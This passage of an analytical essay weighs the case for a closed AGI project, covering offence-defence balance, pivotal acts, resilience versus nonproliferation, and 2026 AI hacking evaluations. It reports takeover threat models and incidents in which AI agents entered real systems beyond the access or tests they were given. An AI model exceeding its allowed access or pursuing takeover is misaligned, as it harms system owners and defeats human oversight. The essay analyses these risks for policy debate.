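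Buterin applies the same idea to an AI that tries to take over. The AI might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another. Secure software, protection against disease and better tools for judging information would each make one of these routes harder. None of these defences requires the good side to have the most powerful AI.

He also thinks the danger often comes from the centre. He says research funded by major governments may have caused the COVID pandemic, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's Project. Buterin also thinks Aschenbrenner's plan to race for a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation.

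The objection Buterin found most compelling is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't wait for better defences and must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability for users, and also for the companies that develop and offer AI. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure the equipment. Liability could improve security in general, but it is a weak deterrent against extinction because no courts would be left to enforce it.

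If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large-scale AI chips could stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so governments could not quietly exempt their militaries.

A defender of the closed project could point out that Buterin's pause gives three organisations power over nearly all advanced AI. This is milder central control than one group's veto over every use of AGI, since the organisations could stop the machines but not direct them. Still, Buterin accepts that, if timelines are short, somebody may have to restrain everybody. He denies the first-system link, because his pause needs no AGI, and hopes to make the offence link false before the pause ends.

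There may be little time to build these defences. Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, so he regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps. The defences would have to be in place worldwide by then, and they would have to stop methods of attack that nobody had thought of, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find. Buterin's best answer is that more secure computers and cleaner air would be worth having even if he were wrong about AI.

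### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock, limit the harm and carry on.

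Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show there is no risk. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it important work. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to catch it.

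Proponents of this view reject the premise that offence has the advantage over defence, because they expect many layers of protection to stand between an unaligned AI and a catastrophe. They also doubt that AGI can be kept within one closed project, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, governments can easily afford to train them, and the cost of training keeps falling. In their view, a society that relied on nonproliferation would have a single point of failure.

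Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar physical bottleneck in AI. MIRI's treaty uses chips as the bottleneck but also restricts research, so the two sides agree that controlling chips would not be enough. They disagree about whether restricting research is tolerable.

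Kapoor and Narayanan prefer software security as a precedent. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded by paying people who reported flaws, testing software automatically and installing repairs faster. Programs that search for security flaws have been superhuman for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited from these programs because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Similarly, biological attackers who get information from an AI still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

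They admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They also admit that slow adoption, which they expect to delay AI's effects on jobs, does not delay an attacker. The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI develops abilities its makers did not expect, which makes it hard to know what to defend.

By late 2026 this school of thought was emphasising more how transformative AI would be. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation, and that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Because they expect highly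 capable models to stay widely available, they want resilience, the most neglected defence, to become central.

Resilience depends on someone surviving the shock. Software engineers survived computer worms and learned from them, but Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try concerns failures that people would not survive. The protection from gradual adoption also assumes that AIs stay within the access people give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without having been given access.

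Narayanan and Kapoor propose a sensible test for policy under uncertainty: prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences pass easily, and Yudkowsky could support all of them. Promoting open models fails the test, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it might make a superintelligence harder to control, and that nonproliferation might even be necessary in that case. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but this would come too late for models already released, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

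### Whether anyone can lock up the knowledge

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, who was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, responded in the legal publication Lawfare to the U.S.-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like program. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that advances in AI have spread rapidly and irreversibly around the world since the transformer appeared in 2017. They think an attempt to lock up knowledge of AGI would probably fail and would slow American progress.

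They want a public, civilian-led programme modelled on Apollo, which would spread AI through the whole economy. Secrecy could also make the public distrust AI. They say that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people came to fear it, partly because of its association with weapons. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, with the greatest rewards going to the country that applies it best, and they reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing.

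Chessen and Martell therefore reject the organisation link's requirement that the project be closed. Their point about wonder weapons also counts against the first-system link, since a group without a decisive advantage could hardly stop every other project.

AI has spread rapidly since 2017, but researchers published much of what spread, so this does not show how much a laboratory could keep secret if it tried. A project could also protect its weights even if its ideas leaked. Chessen and Martell themselves want to guard models against theft and manipulation, because training one might cost $100 billion by 2027.

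If they are right about knowledge, the window link is stronger, because other builders will catch up whatever the leader does. A closed project is then less likely to succeed, but that is no reason to think the other builders would be safe.

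## What follows when each link is removed

People who disagree about a closed AGI project usually disagree about many things at once, and some of those disagreements don't affect the conclusion. One way to find the ones that do is to suppose that a single link in the argument is false, keep the others, and see which of four demands still follow: a preserved lead, no leaks, trustworthy command, and only one project. Any demand that still follows has support other than the removed link. The test doesn't require a view on which links are true.

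The argument also assumes that alignment is slow and hard but not hopeless, though this is not stated in the five links. The last two rows of the table vary that assumption.

| Suppose that... | Preserved lead | No leaks | Trustworthy command | One project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offence link is false | Not needed, but defenders must keep up | Less important | Less important | Harmful |
| The window link is false | Exists without effort | Essential to keep it | More important | No rivals to remove |
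| The first-system link is false because governments can stop the others | Not needed by the builders | Still needed | Needed in governments | Not needed |
| The first-system link is false because nobody can | Only delays the danger | Still needed, to slow the spread | Still needed | Little use |
| The organisation link is false | Not required | Not required | Not required | Loses its main reason |
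| The single-project link is false | Still needed | Still needed | Still needed | Not needed |
| Alignment is quick and easy | A shorter one may do | Needed against misuse | More important | A few might do |
| Alignment takes longer than any lead | Never long enough | Still needed | Needed in whoever enforces a halt | Little use before a halt |

### If defenders could win

The offence link can fail if attack is no easier than defence, or if a small advantage in intelligence doesn't outweigh a large one in resources. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that whether people would have to prevent a hostile AGI from existing, or could simply defend themselves against it, depends on these two factors. In Tyre's example, two AIs with a "smartness" of 150 and 100 command fleets of drones. If a few extra drones make up the difference, people with more factories can hold off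 a smarter enemy.

Tyre concludes that somebody needs to act first if an AI could cheaply or quietly build a weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. If no weapon favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, many aligned AIs could protect everyone, as long as they did not collude and none was far ahead of the rest. A long lead would then itself be dangerous, and merging all the projects into one would remove the defenders. Laboratories would still want to protect their models from criminals, but a single theft would not be fatal.

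If such weapons exist but are expensive and hard to hide, as nuclear weapons are, governments could ban the weapons without restricting AGI. Tyre considers this unstable because governments would have to predict what each new generation of AI might invent and ban it in advance.

### If nobody else were close

Suppose instead that one group had AGI and nobody else could build it for thirty years. The group wouldn't have to protect its lead from faster researchers. It could still destroy the world by accident. *AGI Ruin* describes having only one critical try as a terrible threat by historical standards, even with unlimited time. But the builders could stop whenever they were unsure, which they can't do with a competitor six months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, calls the speed at which other groups catch up central to the case for doom.

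Secrecy would matter just as much, because someone who stole a runnable copy would not have to wait thirty years. Command would matter more, because the group would have a monopoly for decades whether or not it carried out a pivotal act.

### If somebody else could stop the others

Critch and MIRI's present staff want governments to do the stopping, and the offence and window links don't rule this out. Tyre thinks the world needs something like a pivotal act but allows that a state or a coalition of states might carry it out. *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* points out that governments can control AGI without making it, because they have a monopoly on force. Governments have also worked with rivals before, and *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives the example of the United States and Russia limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

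*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) also argues that a government with enough political support can already block an AI project without help from AI. Without that support, blocking someone else's project is illegal, even with an aligned AGI. So the AGI makes the decisive difference only if its owners are willing to break the law, or if the other project is in a country that refuses to stop it. The second case is the difficult one for anyone relying on governments to block projects.

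Protection against theft is still needed after this change. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work on MIRI's governance team, compare an international halt with a US national project, light regulation and a standoff based on sabotage. They list securing model weights and algorithmic secrets as a problem to solve under both a halt and light regulation, although neither involves a pivotal act. Wanting strong security therefore doesn't commit anyone to a national project. The standoff needs an awkward middle level of security, strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another. Barnett and Scher rate the US project low on the risk of misuse but high on the risks of loss of control, war and a bad permanent regime.

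Yudkowsky's own case for secrecy doesn't depend on the act either, since he thinks the AGI must be kept secret for the year or more before anyone can align it. The pivotal act would end the need to guard the weights, because a thief couldn't run a stolen copy if the builders had destroyed everyone else's chips. Without it, somebody has to guard the weights until people can either align such systems or defend against them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

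The first-system link could also be false because nobody can stop the others, not even the first AGI. In that case the lead gives only extra time, and a plan to use that time for a pivotal act will fail.

### What the builders need, and why

The organisation link is an inference, so removing it means accepting all three premises and still thinking that the builders could manage without a lead, secrecy or good command. They could most plausibly do without the lead. If two careful groups reached AGI together and cooperated, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2021 that such groups might, neither would need to be ahead of the other, though they would still need a joint lead over the careless groups. It is much harder to think of a substitute for secrecy during the dangerous year.

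Trustworthy command has two separate requirements. The people in charge must understand the danger, and they must want to use their power for the common good. Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate board is mostly about understanding, which is needed because the system itself is dangerous. A board could destroy the world by publishing an unaligned AGI even if it never planned to stop anyone else.

The demand for exceptionally good leaders comes largely from the pivotal act. Yudkowsky bases it on the period after the act, when one group controls every use of AGI. If other people kept comparable systems, a selfish group could do great harm but could not veto everybody else's future. Some of the demand would remain without a pivotal act, because an AGI that follows orders could help its owners overthrow a government. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise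 AGI development, but tells any such project to prepare for "internal power grabs" as well as theft. So a project needs ordinary checks on its leaders whether or not it plans a pivotal act, but it needs exceptionally good leaders mainly if it intends to leave no one able to resist them.

### One project or an adequate one

Removing the single-project link does not affect the other three demands. An adequate project need not be the only one. In the summary of his standards, Yudkowsky asks for a lead of at least a year over "less cautious competing projects", which allows for competitors.

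Yudkowsky's practical advice in 2017 also allowed for more than one AGI project. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for an adequate lead. Anyone else who wanted one would have to pull ahead of DeepMind, merge with it, or persuade its head, Demis Hassabis, to close more of its research and put less effort into AGI that nobody could align. Of these options, only a merger would reduce the number of projects. For OpenAI, he suggested founding a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening, which would have added a project.

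Competitors may well erode the leader's advantage, but this justifies a single project only if removing them would do less damage than leaving them alone, which Yudkowsky doubted.

### If alignment were easier or harder

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that he had only recently noticed how much people's views about AGI depend on how hard they think alignment is. He realised that his earlier argument that the world would struggle to defend itself against an out-of-control AGI had assumed in several places that alignment was hard, or that making a system safe would make it much less capable. He understands the optimists better when he imagines Anthropic's model Claude becoming steadily smarter and losing its remaining oddities, until a one-line instruction is enough to make it care about a user's long-term interests. Byrnes doesn't believe this will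 happen, but if it did, plenty of capable aligned systems could help with defence, and the offence link would be weaker.

*IABIED Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concludes that people should stop building superintelligence if alignment is extremely difficult and build it if alignment is easy. The argument for a closed project is strongest between these extremes, where a careful project would solve alignment in time but careless builders would not. If alignment takes ten years, even the best-run project runs out of time, and only a long halt would help. If it takes a week, careless builders will probably do it too.

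Nobody knows whether the problem falls in that range. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible", and says a government project's first priority should be to assess the difficulty. The project's leaders would also need to be able to give up on AGI if the problem proved too hard, which is hard to reconcile with a plan whose whole purpose is to build AGI first.

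Alignment could go unsolved even if it is easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even then, people will probably still die unless governments and developers take extinction more seriously. This disagreement is about what people will do as well as how the machines work.

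### How much depends on people

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, similarly thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, because it assumed that people would react too late, refuse to give up benefits and fail to coordinate. These assumptions made MIRI seem overconfident to many people, since nobody can predict society that well.

Rob Bensinger replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023), where "deployment" means the problem of what to do once somebody can build AGI and others soon will. He argued that his pessimism needs strong claims about AI but only weak ones about society, such as the claim that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would.

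That claim looks weak. If each of 50 companies had only a 2 per cent chance of using the system, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With only the five extra actors that Yudkowsky expects after two years, it would be about 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks the danger is nearly certain within that window must therefore assume that those five are much more likely to use the system.

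Bensinger accepts that views about people affect estimates of timing. Two people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might also disagree about whether a good project has eight months or twelve to carry out its pivotal act. He thinks a public panic could delay superintelligence by five or even twenty years, but would still expect a catastrophe in 2055 if nobody had solved the underlying problems. He also concedes that uncertainty about how society will respond is one of his biggest reasons for hope.

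His distinction supports the argument for danger better than the argument for a closed project. He says he would believe that civilisation will do something far harder than it has ever done only if he had a strong model of why it would. A laboratory that met all six of Yudkowsky's requirements would also be doing something no laboratory has done. The argument for danger may need only one careless company, but the remedy needs an exceptionally careful one, and to expect such a company is to make a strong claim about people. MIRI could answer that it never predicted such a project would appear.

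### Obedient AGI in many hands

Seth Herd's argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) depends even more on how people behave. He assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of alignment and still expects a disaster. The people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values, so they will probably build systems that follow their orders. If progress is fairly gradual, the first such system won't be able to build tiny machines that melt every GPU. It will have to hack and sabotage other projects, then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The sabotage could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

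The owners may also lose the nerve to carry out the pivotal act. More groups then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody tells one to hide, build factories underground or away from Earth, and attack when it is ready. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which the first to attack probably wins. This gives an advantage to the person most willing to risk mass death.

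A commenter objected that the two halves of this argument conflict, because if the first attack wins, it is itself the pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be that difficult. Herd replied that an act can be possible but bloody, so decent people may put it off until someone worse goes ahead. This answers the objection, but it makes his conclusion depend heavily on how timid decent people are. In a later edit, he decided that the first groups would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even a risky one.

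Herd's argument changes the offence link by making the attacker an obedient AGI with a dangerous owner. Easy alignment makes theft more dangerous, because a thief could make a stolen model follow the thief's orders. Secrecy and good command therefore still matter even if every AGI does exactly what its operators want, but having a single project does not. Herd thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, and that a small group of owners with similar values might perform a pivotal act together. He mainly hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits.

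Byrnes reaches a related conclusion from the opposite assumption, that alignment will be hard, though not as hard as Yudkowsky expects. He tentatively thinks that pivotal acts, "bad as they are", may be less bad than any other plan.

### Five links at 80 per cent

It is tempting to reduce all this to one number. If each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

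0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the links were independent, multiplying their probabilities would show that an argument that looks strong at every step fails two times out of three. But the links aren't independent. If attack is much easier than defence, a pivotal act is easier too, so evidence for the offence link also supports the first-system link. Evidence for the window link can weaken the first-system link. If rivals are only three months behind, stopping them is urgent, but the first AGI has less time to do it.

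If five claims are each 80 per cent likely, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the claims are always either all true or all false. It is zero if exactly one claim is false in every possible case, which can happen because five 20 per cent chances of failure that never overlap add up to 100 per cent.

Yudkowsky warned in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) against multiplying guesses in this way. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent. Each stage he passed was evidence that he would pass the later ones. The probability assigned to each link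 should therefore be its probability *given that the earlier links are true*.

Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Splitting the offence link in two and giving each half 80 per cent would lower the total from 33 to 26 per cent, although nothing about the world had changed. Some readers objected to calling the method a fallacy, and one forecaster said the best participants in a forecasting tournament used it all the time. The method works if the conditional probabilities are good. Multiplying six doubts about Yudkowsky's six requirements calls for the same caution, since a project that understood the danger would also be more likely to keep its secrets.

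The 33 per cent has another problem, which is that the demands don't all need the whole argument. A ban on leaks doesn't depend on the single-project link, so even on the independent figures its support is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. It also has other routes. If *a* is the chance that the argument supports a demand, and *r* is the chance that something else does when the argument fails, the total is

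*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

If ordinary misuse and spying would justify strict secrecy in 70 per cent of the cases where the argument fails, the total probability that secrecy is justified is about 82 per cent. If other reasons would justify a single project in only 10 per cent of such cases, the total probability that a single project is justified is about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but the gap reflects a real difference. Nearly everyone in the debate who fears advanced AI has some reason to stop thieves from copying it, but far fewer have a reason to want only one developer.

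Three factual disputes change the most entries in the table. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which determines whether having several capable developers protects people or endangers them. The second is how long and how secure the lead is, which determines whether a careful project has time to do anything useful before a rival catches up or someone steals its work. The third is whether anyone can find people fit to control an AGI that obeys them, and keep such people in charge once nobody outside can force them to give it up.

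## Whether AI favours attackers over defenders

People who call AI "offence-dominant" can mean different things. Some mean that attacking takes less effort than defending. Graffiti is offence-dominant in this sense, because a vandal can do damage in a minute that takes a day to clean up, but cities survive it.

Others who say AI favours attackers mean that a single successful attack would be fatal. Suppose that defence is cheap and stops 99 per cent of attacks, but any attack that gets through would kill everyone. If attackers made 100 independent attempts, humanity's chance of surviving would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Bostrom similarly describes people repeatedly drawing inventions from an urn, one of which may destroy civilisation.

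Caution handicaps an aligned AGI defending against an unaligned one. The aligned AGI might have to ask its operators before disconnecting a hospital, stay out of other people's computers and avoid plans with dangerous side effects. An unaligned AGI could ignore these limits, and might win even with less hardware. But aligned systems could work openly, buy what they needed and ask governments for help, while an unaligned one would probably have to hide.

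The offence link requires both a fatal attack and a reason why aligned AGIs would fail to stop it, even though they might outnumber the attackers and have more resources. Either cheap attacks or caution among the defenders might be reason enough. Most of the available evidence is about the cost and success of attacks that people survive, so it bears on only part of the link.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

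*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the balance as how effective an attacker's investment is compared with a defender's. It argues that the balance can shift even when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion.

Their simplest example is a border wall. Walling off half of a border does little good, because invaders can go around the wall. Finishing it doubles the cost but makes it far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications built before the Second World War, did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded.

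Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Imagine a program with N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number

A × (N − D) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

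| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, better tools for both sides help the attacker, because two people who each find one or two flaws will seldom find the same ones. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, the defender has repaired so many that further improvement helps the defence. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers are unlikely to know the same flaws that defenders find, so investment in finding flaws would strongly favour attackers. In this model, his argument holds until both sides find most of the flaws.

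Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools for finding software flaws could help either side in the short term. Attackers might gain first, but the tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, they thought defence would win decisively if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. In the model, no new flaws appear and attackers can't use any flaw the defender has found. In practice, many organisations take months to install a patch.

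Defence can have the advantage in this model and still not be good enough to make the offence link false. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990, the attacker has about ten that work. That is a great improvement for a company worried about theft, particularly if a thief has to exploit several flaws in a row to succeed, but ten is still too many if any one of them could lead to extinction.

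The model also applies only when the number of places to guard is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence fits it, although defence against swarms of drones might. A superintelligence that kept inventing new kinds of attack could create new places to guard before the defender had secured the existing ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave out the advantage of striking first, which is central to Herd's fear about obedient AGIs controlled by many different parties.

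### What the strongest models can do to a network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack designed by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The target was a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

The hardest test, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than the others, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

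AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems but gave them no hint of how to do it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of runs, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
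| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both successful models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. The network was smaller and tidier than most real ones, and it lacked some of Windows' protections and the latest security updates. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer layer. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

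The test's most important limitation here is that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, although the network's computers had automatic protection. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice a typical attack by the faster model. The test is good evidence that AI can now break through strong fixed defences, but it doesn't show what would happen if defenders responded.

A model that succeeds on one network may still fail on others. Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, gave the model 226 challenges involving real systems. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement in one generation, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

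OpenAI has a "Critical" category for the most dangerous hacking abilities. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level, but before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had.

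### What attackers have been doing

Criminals had not yet matched these results. On 24 November, a week before AISI published its findings, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

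A week later the same agency responded to AISI's test with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described what ordinary attackers were doing with cheap tools, while the later one described what the best models could do with their safeguards off. Defenders therefore have some time, but only until attackers can get models as good as GPT-6 Astra.

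Cheap AI tools can do a good deal of harm in the meantime. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that were handing more of their decisions to AI. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI a target and only rudimentary instructions, and it broke in after 90 minutes. Loui said the attackers often used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

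"Nearly all preventable" means that organisations could have protected themselves, but many had not. An ordinary company can take some optimism from this, because the remedy is known and mostly affordable. But an unaligned AI looking for computers to run on would not need to break into any particular network. It could ignore the well-protected networks and take over the poorly protected ones, which are part of what Christiano calls the free energy an AI would need to grow.

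The NCSC's evidence also comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. Current hacking programs are noisy and so easy to detect, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that future ones might be built for stealth. A stealthy attack that used a new method could be missing from the agency's records. The finding that nothing was novel is therefore stronger evidence about common criminals than about the most skilled attackers.

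AI models have also got into real systems without any criminal asking them to. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents are closer to what the offence link describes, because the models went beyond the tests their developers had set. The basic methods also suggest that ordinary security would have stopped most of the incidents.

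### What defenders have been doing

The same skills help defenders, who can search their own software before an attacker does. According to MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during testing, and OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there had been no comparable rise in attacks by late September. This suggests that defenders got a head start, although later NCSC figures show that attacks began to rise at about that time.

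Nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders gained more overall. The number of patches is a poor measure of safety, because a patch does nothing until somebody installs it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Installing patches in a hurry can also cause problems. By November, US policymakers were looking into outages that seemed to result partly from the widespread patching of flaws that AI had found.

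The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Automated defences are not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Defenders might need to be more careful because their AI's mistakes can harm the systems they are protecting. An attacker whose AI crashes a target computer can try another one, but if a defender's AI wrongly shuts down a hospital's network, it causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

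This is a small but real example of caution handicapping defenders. The handicap will shrink if organisations give defensive AI more freedom as it proves reliable. But a more capable system can also do more damage by mistake, so its owners might want to supervise it more closely. Yudkowsky expects the first aligned AGI to need constant supervision, which would make the handicap severe at the worst time.

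Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears away the brush that makes such fires so dangerous. The brush stands for old, neglected software. His comparison closely matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers gain first and defenders later. Supporters of resilience can take some encouragement from it, as long as society recovers from the damage.

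### Why disease may be harder to defend against

A programmer can write a software patch once and send it to millions of computers within hours, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Researchers in China published the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, but large vaccination campaigns didn't begin in Western countries until that December, after the virus had spread around the world.

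AI might not shorten this delay by much if it only speeds up design. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days, and most of the following months went on testing, approval and manufacturing. Defences that work against many diseases, such as the air filters in Buterin's imaginary pandemic, avoid this delay because people can install them before an outbreak. But people would have to install them in a great many buildings, mostly without an emergency to motivate them.

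Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers face physical obstacles too. But an attacker needs to overcome these obstacles only once, while the defence has to reach billions of people. An attack that moves faster than the response is therefore more plausible in biology than in computing. The COVID example shows that the response to a new disease can be slow, but not that AI has made such an attack easy.

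In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will shift the balance between attack and defence. He begins with an imaginary social media argument in which one person fears that AI will help anybody make a bioweapon and another replies that he can ask his own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok thinks people have usually been wrong to expect new technology to upset the balance. According to the summary of his case in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, attack and defence have both improved enormously in computing and biology over the past century, but attacks have not become more common relative to use of the technology.

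He also relies on a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* concedes that the lack of a trend hints at an interesting kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, there is no reliable defence against a large nuclear missile attack. Nuclear missiles have still killed nobody in war since 1945 because the governments that own them have chosen not to fire, but an unaligned AGI might not be deterred.

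*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be massively upset with past forecasts that oil would run out and civilisation would collapse. Oil prices did rise, but this gave companies a reason to find more oil. Similarly, a wave of attacks gives people a reason to spend more on defence. This is reasonable to expect for hacking, where survivors learn from each attack. The incentive offers much less protection against a fatal attack, because the first warning could be the attack itself.

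### From hacking to superintelligence

None of the 2026 attacks could have killed everyone. To destroy humanity, an AI that controlled many computers would still have to use them to cause physical harm, perhaps through disease, weapons or people it had persuaded to help. Defenders might be better at stopping some of these than others. The cyber evidence makes it more plausible that an AI could gain control of many computers, but it has little bearing on whether the AI could then cause physical harm on that scale.

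Yudkowsky bases his case on the new kinds of attack he expects from a superintelligence, not on trends in hacking, and no record of familiar attacks can rule out new ones. His argument about the first critical try also applies to defences that have only faced weaker systems. His claim is therefore hard to test before it matters. But it depends on greater intelligence being able to overcome greater resources, which researchers can study with weaker systems.

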